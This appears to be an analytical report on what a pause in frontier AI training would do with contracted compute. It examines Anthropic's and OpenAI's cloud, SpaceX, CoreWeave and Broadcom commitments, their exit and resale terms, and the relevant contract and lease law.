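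By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed a training run. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

On September 12, OpenAI and three other labs endorsed a slower pace. Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost". Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

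### What smaller slowdowns would free

Anthropic has delayed pretraining one model until January, but the rest of its research and development continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on compute in six weeks. If its final training runs use less than a quarter of its compute, as OpenAI's probably did in 2025, the delay frees less than $1.1 billion of compute.

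Anthropic's researchers could easily use that much compute themselves. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another generation of models and would spend the time and compute on post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. If so, Anthropic might have used the chips in much the same way without the delay.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

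Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short, and Amodei proposes that a law require 60 to 90 days. Either waiting period could leave every chip busy, because the lab could keep using its previous model for research and the new one for safety work.

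Yet a waiting period could slow AI development more than postponing a training run would. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up 14-day waits as AI took over more of the research, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The amount of compute a policy frees is therefore a poor guide to how much the policy slows development.

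Larsen and Dean propose a third kind of slowdown, a cap on the share of a lab's compute that can go to making models more capable. In their example, the lab cuts that share from 64% to 19%, and the share used for serving models rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, by about a year.

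A cap set as a percentage of a lab's chips would give the lab a reason to keep them. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and may use 15% of them, or 15,000, to make its models more capable. If it gives up 40,000 chips, its allowance falls to 9,000. So it might keep chips that it has trouble finding customers for, and might even want to rent more.

A lab that moved its training chips to serving customers may well have trouble keeping them busy. Serving would have to grow about 2.7-fold in Larsen and Dean's example, and if every frontier lab made the same change at once, they would all be looking for customers. They could cut prices, spend more on safety research or leave some chips idle.

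### What a law could restrict

Amodei's outline for US legislation would go further than any of these measures. It would let the government block a company from training a frontier model or using one internally if this posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined process so that its decisions weren't secret or arbitrary. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a related proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

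This is a proposal for a bill. Mowshowitz lists three existing bills that Amodei supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but Amodei offers them as ways to restrain China while US companies take precautions, not as his plan for controlling what US labs train.

### Whether the next user would be free to train

A legal halt to all frontier training would also apply to whoever used a paused lab's chips next. Google DeepMind, for example, could use Anthropic's TPUs to serve models or run smaller experiments, but not to train a new frontier model.

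The conditional rule in Amodei's outline could instead shift compute from one lab to another. Suppose the government blocked Anthropic's next model because its security was too weak, while Google DeepMind passed the same test. Google could take back TPUs that Anthropic no longer needed and train on them legally. The effect on chip use would be much like that of one lab pausing alone, except that the government would have chosen which lab stopped.

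Companies that are behind would also have some freedom. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. If Amazon's AI team were well short of it, for example, the team could use freed chips to train better models until it came close enough for the law to apply. That would help it catch up but wouldn't immediately push the frontier forward. Companies that only run existing models, or use chips for something like drug design, could carry on as before.

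If a US law applied only to companies based in the US, a foreign lab might be able to rent the same cluster in Texas and train there. If the law applied to the data center, the owner would have to refuse the training job no matter who the customer was. Amodei's outline regulates AI companies, so whether it covered foreign tenants would depend on how Congress defined "AI company."

Enforcement could be difficult even when the next user is clearly covered. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. If auditors check only the frontier labs, they lose track of a cluster that moves from Anthropic to a small cloud company's customer. To follow it, they would need records from the chips' owner as well as from the lab that used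 to rent them.

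## What the labs owe and when either side can leave

Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total by 2036, and it would owe all of it even if it paused training. Its contracts with SpaceX are the big exception, since either company can end them in the first half of 2027. OpenAI has signed contracts of a similar size, but few of their exit terms are public.

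### How a minimum commitment works

If a lab spends less with a supplier than the minimum it committed to, it still has to pay the rest. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, quotes the Google terms: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's terms are similar.

How much a pause costs the lab depends on when the supplier checks for a shortfall. Suppose Novalab, the invented lab, promises a cloud company $10 billion over ten years and plans to use $1 billion of capacity a year. In the second year it pauses training and uses only $400 million. If the supplier checks every year, Novalab must pay the missing $600 million and gets nothing for it. If the supplier checks only at the end of the ten years, Novalab owes nothing more for now. It can use an extra $75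 million a year for the remaining eight years and never pay for unused capacity.

How often Google and Amazon check isn't public. Zinner says the payments are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions" but doesn't give details either. If they check yearly, Anthropic would owe the money anyway and might as well keep the capacity through a pause. If they check only at the end, Anthropic would save cash by using less in 2027, so it would have more reason to let Amazon rent the chips to someone else.

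A take-or-pay contract for a reserved block of chips is usually stricter. Sean (2026) explains in *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment* that the supplier bills for the block once it has delivered it, whether or not the chips are in use. Before delivery, the lab is committed to the block but isn't billed for it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's contracts with Nscale are take-or-pay.

### What Anthropic has promised

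The table lists Anthropic's biggest commitments. Some figures are minimums ("at least") and others are maximums ("up to"), so adding them up would give a misleading total.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
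| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion in the September draft | Five years for the first lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, starting in January and March 2027 |
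| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Not public | Not public |
| Lambda | About $40 billion (inferred) | Not public | $34.9 billion of it ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building |

The amounts and dates for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, which covers the November 2 amendment to the prospectus. Zinner's account of the first filing lists the same grounds for leaving, as does AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which covers the November 10 amendment. The sources differ only on Microsoft's end date, which was May 2033 in the earlier filings. The Lambda figure is the $475 billion in cloud commitments that Kahn reported in October, minus the amounts for the other suppliers.

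Anthropic can't end its contract with Google just by deciding to train less, because that decision isn't a breach by Google. A legal ban on training might not let Anthropic leave either. Contracts often excuse a party when events beyond its control make performance impossible, but Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers. It isn't public whether its contracts have a special provision for such a ban.

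Spread evenly over the contracts, the minimums are about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, by Sean's arithmetic. Google's and Amazon's alone total $27.5 billion a year. Excluding the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, Anthropic spent $4.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of about $19 billion a year. It must therefore use much more of both clouds in later years to reach the minimums. If a long pause kept its use flat, it could have to pay for a shortfall even without giving up any chips.

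The commitments have also grown. Between the September draft and the November 2 amendment, Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. SpaceX's maximum rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. The exit terms only determine what Anthropic can do without the supplier's consent, and companies that renegotiate this often could also agree to a smaller contract, especially if the supplier had another customer waiting.

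### How much of the total could fall away

EconoTimes reports that about half of the $900.9 billion of obligations in Anthropic's November 10 amendment is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. AIStockWire reports that leases that hadn't started by September 30 make up about half of the total. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting financing or permits.

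In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments, just under a quarter, as conditional or terminable, according to both Cape Fear Advisors and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Published accounts of the newer amendment don't update this figure, but the total grew by only $5.5 billion, so the share has probably not changed much.

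Very little of this flexibility comes soon enough for a pause in 2027. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the year from September 30, only $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable.

That $4.3 billion can't include all the SpaceX payments Anthropic could avoid. Anthropic could leave both SpaceX agreements by the end of May, and June through September would cost about $12 billion at the full rate. Anthropic may have counted its payments to SpaceX only up to the first possible exit, or it may have treated them all as firm because neither side could give notice yet. In the second case, less of the $900.9 billion is unavoidable than the total suggests.

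But the total leaves out some large deals without a fixed price. Anthropic estimates that these will cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Radar Digital. Most of this is for TPU capacity that suppliers including Google will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn puts the customers' remaining commitments in June at about $10.8 billion. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. It is hard to say whether planning this way would cover a long pause. A year without new models might reduce revenue more than an ordinary bad year, and the bills would keep rising.

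### What SpaceX's shorter terms cost

In the passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX said in May that either party could end its first Anthropic contracts on 90 days' notice. It didn't mention any initial period. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX relied on this short notice period in June when it explained to US regulators why it hadn't filed the contracts.

The terms in Anthropic's October prospectus were longer. Each agreement now has an initial period in which neither side can cancel, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' written notice. The two companies may have added the initial periods as Anthropic took more capacity.

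Buyers generally pay more for the right to leave early. Cape Fear Advisors compared what AI companies pay per megawatt a year under contracts of different lengths:

| How long the buyer is bound | Price per megawatt a year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX) | $22 million to $50 million, as estimated by the bank HSBC |
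| Three years (the cloud company IREN) | Over $20 million |
| Five years (IREN and Nscale) | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

These contracts are for different chips and sites, so their length probably explains only part of the price gap. But a lab that signs for five years might pay half as much, or less, than one that can leave in a few months. A lab that thinks it may need to pause could treat the higher price as insurance. Anthropic seems to have bought the SpaceX capacity because it needed chips quickly, but it also got that insurance.

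HSBC's range also gives a rough size for the SpaceX deals. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would be renting between about 740 and 1,690 MW.

### If Anthropic cut back in January 2027

Suppose Anthropic decides at the start of January 2027 to stop training for the rest of the year and use as little compute as its contracts allow. SpaceX has finished delivering by then, so Anthropic is paying it $3.1 billion a month.

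1. **January.** Anthropic gives notice on the first SpaceX agreement. It keeps paying for both.
2. **Early April.** The first agreement ends. By now Anthropic has also given notice on the second, which it could do from March.
3. **End of May.** The second agreement ends, and Anthropic stops paying SpaceX.

The saving depends on how the $3.1 billion splits between the two agreements, which Anthropic hasn't published. Anthropic would avoid about nine months of payments, or $28 billion, if nearly all of it were in the first agreement, and seven months, or $22 billion, if nearly all of it were in the second. If the first were still worth $1.25 billion a month, the price of the original deal, the saving would be about $24 billion.

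Anthropic would still pay SpaceX between $9 billion and $16 billion in 2027. Its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts and the Broadcom leases would continue. Cape Fear Advisors reads the payment table in the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's longer-term commitments come to $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that haven't started. As its other suppliers deliver new chips, Anthropic might have almost as much capacity at the end of the year as at the beginning, even without SpaceX.

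Anthropic might not be able to cancel only part of an agreement. Zinner describes a right to cancel each agreement as a whole, so dropping a third of the SpaceX chips would probably need SpaceX's consent.

Anthropic's current delay in training is too short for it to give up SpaceX's clusters. Anthropic might not get the chips back once it left, so it would leave only if it expected a pause to last well beyond three months.

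SpaceX may already have another customer for them. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Google wants more. If he is right and Anthropic gives notice, its chips could go to Google DeepMind's parent company.

### What is known about OpenAI's contracts

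A similar example isn't possible for OpenAI because its filing is still confidential. AIStockWire used suppliers' filings and company announcements to add up $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both totals exclude data-center leases.

| Supplier | Amount | What is public about leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Nothing |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Nothing |
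| Amazon | $138 billion (inferred) | Nothing |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Partly cancelable |
| Cerebras | $20 billion (inferred) | Partly cancelable |

The Amazon figure is the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for both labs minus Anthropic's minimum. It is $100 billion more than the contract OpenAI signed with Amazon in November 2025, so the two companies have evidently enlarged the deal. The Cerebras figure comes from a similar subtraction.

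The top three contracts make up 94% of the total. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel them, how much notice it would have to give, or whether it owes a payment for using too little compute. AIStockWire warns against inferring from this lack of disclosure that OpenAI has a right to cancel.

In the best-known contract, OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 GW of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). That is about $13 million per megawatt a year, or about $20 million if the 4.5 GW includes cooling and other overheads. Both prices are far below the rate CoreWeave charges for rentals of a few months. Oracle would be unlikely to accept so little if OpenAI could leave at short notice, so the contract probably binds OpenAI for most of its term.

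Oracle's filings add little. At the end of August it reported $664 billion of contracted revenue still to come from all its customers, and OpenAI's contract could account for as much as 45% of that. In November Oracle gave an assurance that it could afford to build the clusters, but this did not cover what happens if OpenAI wants fewer of them (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

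Suppliers can disclose so little about such enormous contracts because the main US test for reporting dependence on a customer looks at only a single year. Cape Fear Advisors explain that the test is whether the customer provides 10% of that year's revenue. A contract worth many times that amount over its whole life can therefore go unmentioned while its payments are still small.

In its filing, SB Energy reports a backlog of about $439 billion but expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months. It calls the backlog a "hypothetical estimate". If OpenAI paused in 2027, it would probably have little to pay yet at SB Energy's Ohio and Texas sites, although the Ohio lease would still bind it later.

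OpenAI's ability to pay may matter as much as its exit terms. Its contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, less than they had believed. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. If OpenAI stopped growing during a pause, it might ask Oracle for easier terms long before any right to cancel took effect.

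### Who could cut a lab off

A supplier could also withdraw from a lab, and not necessarily because of a pause. Anthropic warned investors that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer that doesn't pay, breaks the law or endangers other customers. Unlike cancellation, suspension can take effect within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have negotiated their own contracts, and nobody has published the suspension clauses. Accounts of the prospectus describe how Anthropic can cancel its contracts with Google and Amazon, but not how those companies can cancel.

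The Broadcom leases give Anthropic its clearest protection, because neither Anthropic nor its supplier can cancel them unless there is a default.

SpaceX can end the agreements by giving notice as easily as Anthropic can. On November 8, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that SpaceX could use this right to raise its prices. If data-center capacity became scarce, he said, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer Anthropic new ones at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, states that Musk replied the same evening. He said the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap and plentiful, and that neither side should complain about how the bet turns out.

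Musk didn't rule out using the right, but Palihapitiya's prices seem too high. Doubling the price would cost Anthropic $6.2 billion a month, more than its revenue of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Even if its revenue had grown a lot by spring, Anthropic would probably give up some of the chips and ration its customers before paying that much. A smaller increase seems more likely.

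SpaceX also has reasons to keep Anthropic. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so cutting it off would cost SpaceX a lot of revenue unless someone else took the chips at once. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that SpaceX stands to receive the $120.5 billion even though Musk has criticized Claude in public.

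SpaceX's own AI work might be a stronger motive. The Chinese report describes SpaceX as renting out capacity that it isn't yet using for its Grok models. If SpaceX wanted that capacity back, a high price might not be enough to keep it renting the capacity out.

Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips in time. It typically arranges capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), while SpaceX has to give only three months' notice. Anthropic could move its most urgent work to its other clusters, as it could in a pause, but it would then have to cut back on training or research. SpaceX could therefore force Anthropic into a partial pause.

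**Late delivery.** A supplier that delivers late can hold up a lab's next model, though the lab keeps the chips it already has. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule, according to Sean. Its contract with Anthropic began in November, but it isn't clear whether the delay affects Anthropic. If it does, Anthropic can cancel the undelivered blocks of capacity, which would reduce what it owes Microsoft but leave it short of chips.

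The risk is greater at suppliers that still have to borrow. Anthropic warned that capacity from such companies may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and AMD's deal depends on agreeing prices and financing terms. In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped lending to companies that earn money only from AI data centers, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. SpaceX competes with these companies, so he has an interest in making them look weak. If he is right, though, Anthropic will depend on SpaceX for longer, just as SpaceX gains the right to leave.

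State governments can slow the supply of new clusters. Palihapitiya based his argument on the expectation that newly elected Democratic governors would end tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a pause in approving new ones. A pause would let running clusters like Abilene continue operating and make them more valuable. A lab that gave up capacity during a pause would find it even harder to replace.

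The federal government can target a particular lab. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and on August 27, 2026 a judge ordered the Pentagon to reverse the decision. The Information (2026) reported that the judge called the blacklisting illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the Trump administration.

The danger to Anthropic's compute depends on how far such a blacklisting reaches. If it only stops military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, Anthropic loses customers and has more chips than it needs. If it stops them from doing any business with Anthropic, then Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all work for the US military, would have to choose between the Pentagon and one of their biggest tenants. Anthropic could then lose most of its compute without breaching any contract.

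That didn't happen in 2026. Nscale signed its agreements with Anthropic two days before the ruling, and SpaceX added capacity as late as October. The ruling makes a repeat less likely, at least where the motive is so plain. A government with a better legal case, such as evidence that a lab's models had become dangerous, might have more success. It could then stop a lab from training by pressuring four or five suppliers, without a law against training.

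## Who may use capacity that is paid for but unused

Chips that a lab stops using would sit idle only if nobody else had the right to use them or a company with a veto blocked everyone else. On a shared cloud, the owner can usually rent the chips to another customer without asking the lab. If the lab has reserved a cluster, the lab and the owner probably both have to agree before anyone else can use it. A lab that leases the physical chips decides whether they run, but it may need permission to sublet them.

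### Three ways to pay for chips

Suppose Novalab, the invented lab, pauses training and no longer needs 10,000 chips. It might have promised a cloud company a minimum amount of spending and rented the chips from that company's general pool. When Novalab releases the chips, they return to the pool and another customer can rent them the same day. Novalab may still owe the difference between what it spent and the minimum it promised, so the cloud company could collect twice for the same chips.

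If Novalab has instead reserved a particular cluster, the owner has to keep those machines free even when Novalab isn't using them, much as a hotel holds a room for a guest who has paid but hasn't arrived.

A chip lease gives Novalab more direct control. An owner like AI XPV Platform has no use of its own for the racks, so any new user would have to get access through Novalab.

| Contract | Likely arrangement | What is unknown |
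|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft | Spending minimums | Which clusters, if any, they also reserve |
| OpenAI with Microsoft and Amazon | Probably spending minimums | How much of the capacity OpenAI has reserved |
| OpenAI with Oracle | Reserved clusters | Whether either side may bring in another user |
| OpenAI with CoreWeave | Reserved clusters | The terms of individual orders |
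| Anthropic with SpaceX | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, probably reserved | Whether SpaceX may use idle chips |
| Anthropic with Nscale | Take-or-pay, so probably reserved | Resale terms |
| Anthropic's TPU leases | Chip leases | Whether Anthropic may sublet |
| OpenAI with SB Energy in Ohio | Lease of a data center | Who will own the chips, and whether OpenAI may sublet |

The big cloud contracts are the hardest to classify. Anthropic's spending minimums set the least it must pay, but don't specify which machines it gets. Amazon built Project Rainier with Anthropic in mind, and Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Both suppliers may therefore set aside particular machines for Anthropic under contracts that look like simple promises to spend. The 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus don't settle whether they do. Rijo lists a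 chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google among them, but no cloud contract.

Chips that haven't arrived yet are a simpler case. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. If a paused lab and its supplier agreed to delay a delivery, the lab wouldn't pay for idle chips and the supplier could use them in the meantime.

### What OpenAI agreed with CoreWeave

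CoreWeave has filed one of its OpenAI contracts with US regulators, so outsiders can check who may use idle chips under it. The *Master Services Agreement*, signed in May 2025, gives OpenAI "exclusive use" of the machines it reserves. CoreWeave can't put another customer on them as long as OpenAI pays. CoreWeave isn't allowed to look at OpenAI's data, but it can collect statistics on how much of the capacity is in use, so it would notice if a cluster went unused.

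OpenAI also may not rent, lease or resell any part of the service to another company "unless mutually agreed". It may use the machines only for its own business, which includes providing services to customers. Without asking CoreWeave, OpenAI could therefore run ChatGPT for more people, or perhaps train a custom model for a paying client, but it could not give another lab the machines for that lab's own work.

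Transferring the whole contract might be easier than subletting part of the capacity. Either company can transfer the entire agreement if the other consents, and the other may not unreasonably refuse. The ban on resale has no such limit on refusals, so CoreWeave could refuse a sublease simply because it would rather rent its own spare machines to the same customer.

Individual orders take precedence over this main agreement, and their terms are confidential, so the rules for a particular cluster could be looser or stricter.

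CoreWeave's December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta similarly requires Meta to get written approval before renting out its capacity. The contract covers both reserved machines and prepaid credits that Meta can spend on any of CoreWeave's machines. Unspent credits don't reserve particular chips, so CoreWeave can rent the chips to someone else.

Under its public terms, Microsoft forbids customers to resell or redistribute Azure services. OpenAI and Anthropic may have negotiated an exception. Without one, neither lab could sublet its Azure capacity, but Microsoft could still rent out any capacity the labs hadn't reserved.

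Anthropic would have a better chance of subletting its leased TPUs. Their owner has no other customers from whom a subtenant might have rented, and the owner's lenders would still receive rent from Anthropic. Fluidstack, which runs the machines, would also have to cooperate.

### What the law adds

These contracts settle most questions about unused capacity themselves. The general law matters where they leave a gap.

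Take-or-pay clauses have long been used in natural gas contracts. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line* (1987), a federal appeals court treated such a clause as letting the buyer keep its promise either by taking the gas or by paying for it. By the same reasoning, a lab that pays for idle chips hasn't broken its contract, so the supplier has no duty to reduce the lab's bill by finding another user.

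The supplier may rent the declined capacity to another customer if the lab only promised to spend a certain amount, but not if the lab bought exclusive use of a cluster. The gas cases are an imperfect guide, because gas that a buyer declines can stay in the ground until later, while an unused hour of computing time can't be saved.

US states differ on whether a landlord must look for a new tenant, and any such duty begins only after the old tenant has left or stopped paying. In *Holy Properties v. Kenneth Cole Productions* (1995), New York's highest court held that a commercial landlord could leave the space empty and still claim the rent. The Texas Property Code requires the landlord to try to find a new tenant, and a lease can't waive that duty. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack rents buildings in both states, so a default could oblige a Texas landlord to look for a new tenant while a New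 York landlord waited.

Chips come under different rules from buildings. Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for leased equipment, lets the owner lease the equipment to someone else after a default. An owner who keeps the equipment can generally claim only the difference between the agreed rent and the market rent, unless the lease sets the damages in another way. At the high chip rents of 2026, that difference might be small or zero, which would give the owner a strong reason to find a new user. A court might not apply these rules to a cloud contract, because the supplier provides a service along with the machines.

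OpenAI and CoreWeave chose New York law but wrote their own rule for a default. If CoreWeave ends the contract because OpenAI has breached it, service normally continues for a transition period. CoreWeave must then use its best efforts to sell or transfer the servers, although it doesn't have to accept commercially unreasonable terms. The proceeds reduce what OpenAI owes. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to agree on what would be enough. Meta gets the same deduction, but its contract doesn't require CoreWeave to make this effort.

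### If a government order stops the work

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also has public suspension terms, unlike most of the labs' other large contracts. These terms show how a law against training could leave chips idle.

If a law barred OpenAI from training but let it keep serving customers, OpenAI would still have to pay CoreWeave, because CoreWeave could still supply the machines. The clause on events beyond either company's control covers government restrictions, but it doesn't excuse payment for services that CoreWeave provides. OpenAI would be in much the same position as if it had paused training voluntarily.

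A regulator might instead order CoreWeave to cut OpenAI off. CoreWeave could then suspend the service, and OpenAI would owe nothing for the lost time unless its own breach was the sole cause. CoreWeave would have to restore the service as soon as it reasonably could, which would make it hard to promise the machines to anyone else. They might then sit idle and earn CoreWeave nothing.

If this continued, one of the companies would probably soon want a way out. If the order counted as an event beyond CoreWeave's control, OpenAI could cancel the affected orders after 30 days. CoreWeave could then look for another customer, but OpenAI would have little reason to cancel if it owed nothing and expected to resume.

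### Who would get the chips after a default

Lenders and guarantors would become important if a long pause cost the lab so many customers that it could no longer pay.

**Anthropic's TPUs.** Broadcom's right to take over the first lease or have the racks sold gives it a say in who uses them after a default. The proceeds of a sale would go to the lenders first. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom would then cover any remaining shortfall on the two parts of the debt it supports, up to a reported $29 billion.

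If $20 billion of that debt remained and the racks sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would owe the lenders the other $8 billion. Every extra dollar from the buyer would save Broadcom a dollar, and the racks would lose value as newer chips came out. Broadcom would therefore want a quick sale at a high price, whoever the buyer was.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Broadcom will also absorb losses on the second group of leased chips. Its support covers only part of the financing, an amount that Broadcom says is equal to the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, whose claim comes second. Broadcom calls its promise "residual value support", so it presumably makes up the difference if the chips are worth less than the debt it covers. It isn't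 clear whether Broadcom could take over this lease as well.

Google has a similar role at Lake Mariner, where it can take over Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack stops paying rent. It could instead pay to end the lease. That money would go toward the project's debt, and the building's owner would have to find another tenant.

Google could thus gain the right to a building full of TPUs just as Broadcom was trying to sell the chips. Google would be an obvious buyer, and Google DeepMind could end up training on chips that Anthropic had lost. OpenAI might also bid. Apollo lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the labs that the financing platform should supply, although OpenAI's chips from Broadcom would probably have a different design.

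It is less clear who would take over at PORTS-Pike, OpenAI's Ohio campus. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes the talks in July, before OpenAI signed the lease. The loan was to cover OpenAI's lease and some construction costs, but not the chips, which could more than double the project's cost to over $500 billion. Nvidia's August guarantee also excludes the chips.

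After a default, SB Energy would still own the data center and would need a new tenant. Nobody has said publicly whether Nvidia could take over OpenAI's lease or choose the next tenant. If another company owned the chips, it would need SB Energy's agreement to keep running them there, so neither company could offer a new user a working cluster alone. Nvidia would have more influence if it also financed the chips. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was considering a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chip purchases for OpenAI.

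OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at some point in the next four months. This would give CoreWeave some time to find another customer for its clusters before it lost the income.

CoreWeave's lenders may also have a say in who uses the capacity. A loan document that Boardroom Alpha republished covers one order under an earlier OpenAI agreement, from March 2025. CoreWeave transferred that order to a company that is jointly responsible for the loan. The lenders evidently relied on OpenAI's payments, and they might object to replacing OpenAI with a customer less able to pay. A sublease would worry them less, because OpenAI would still owe the payments.

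Nvidia has also promised that through 2032 it will buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia described this as a way to guarantee that computing capacity would be available. The promise probably doesn't cover chips that OpenAI has reserved and paid for, since CoreWeave has already sold that capacity. It could apply after a default, once CoreWeave had the machines back. Nvidia could then use them itself or, if its contract allowed, let another company use them.

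The promise is also small compared with CoreWeave's business. Spread over about seven years, $6.3 billion is $900 million a year. At $16 million per megawatt a year, that would pay for about 56 MW, or 7% of the capacity CoreWeave had running in early 2026. If a large tenant failed, CoreWeave would still have to find other customers.

### Who gains if the chips run

Idle chips could be earning rent for somebody. Suppose a lab pays $16 million per megawatt a year for a 100 MW cluster and doesn't need it for six months. The lab still owes $800 million for that time. CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt a year for rentals of a few months. If a new user paid half that rate for the six months, the cluster would bring in another $1 billion.

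| What happens to the cluster | Owner receives | Lab's position |
|---|---|---|
| It sits idle | $0.8 billion | Loses $0.8 billion |
| The owner rents it out and keeps the money | $1.8 billion | Loses $0.8 billion |
| The lab sublets it and keeps the money | $0.8 billion | Gains $0.2 billion |
| Both agree to rent it out and split the money | $1.3 billion | Loses $0.3 billion |

The example leaves out the cost of extra electricity and of preparing the cluster for a new user. Leaving the cluster idle would be the cheapest choice for the two companies together only if those costs reached $1 billion.

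A ban on resale doesn't have to keep chips idle, because the owner and the lab renegotiate their contracts often and both would know that the machines were unused. The ban mainly strengthens the owner's position in negotiating its share of the rent from a new user. The lab's right to exclusive use strengthens the lab's position in the same way, since the owner can't rent out a reserved cluster without offering the lab something in return.

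The two companies might still fail to agree during a short pause. Each could hold out for weeks for a larger share, and a new user would hesitate to use the cluster if the lab could demand it back at any time. If the pause lasted six months or more, these reasons alone seem unlikely to keep the companies from collecting $1 billion.

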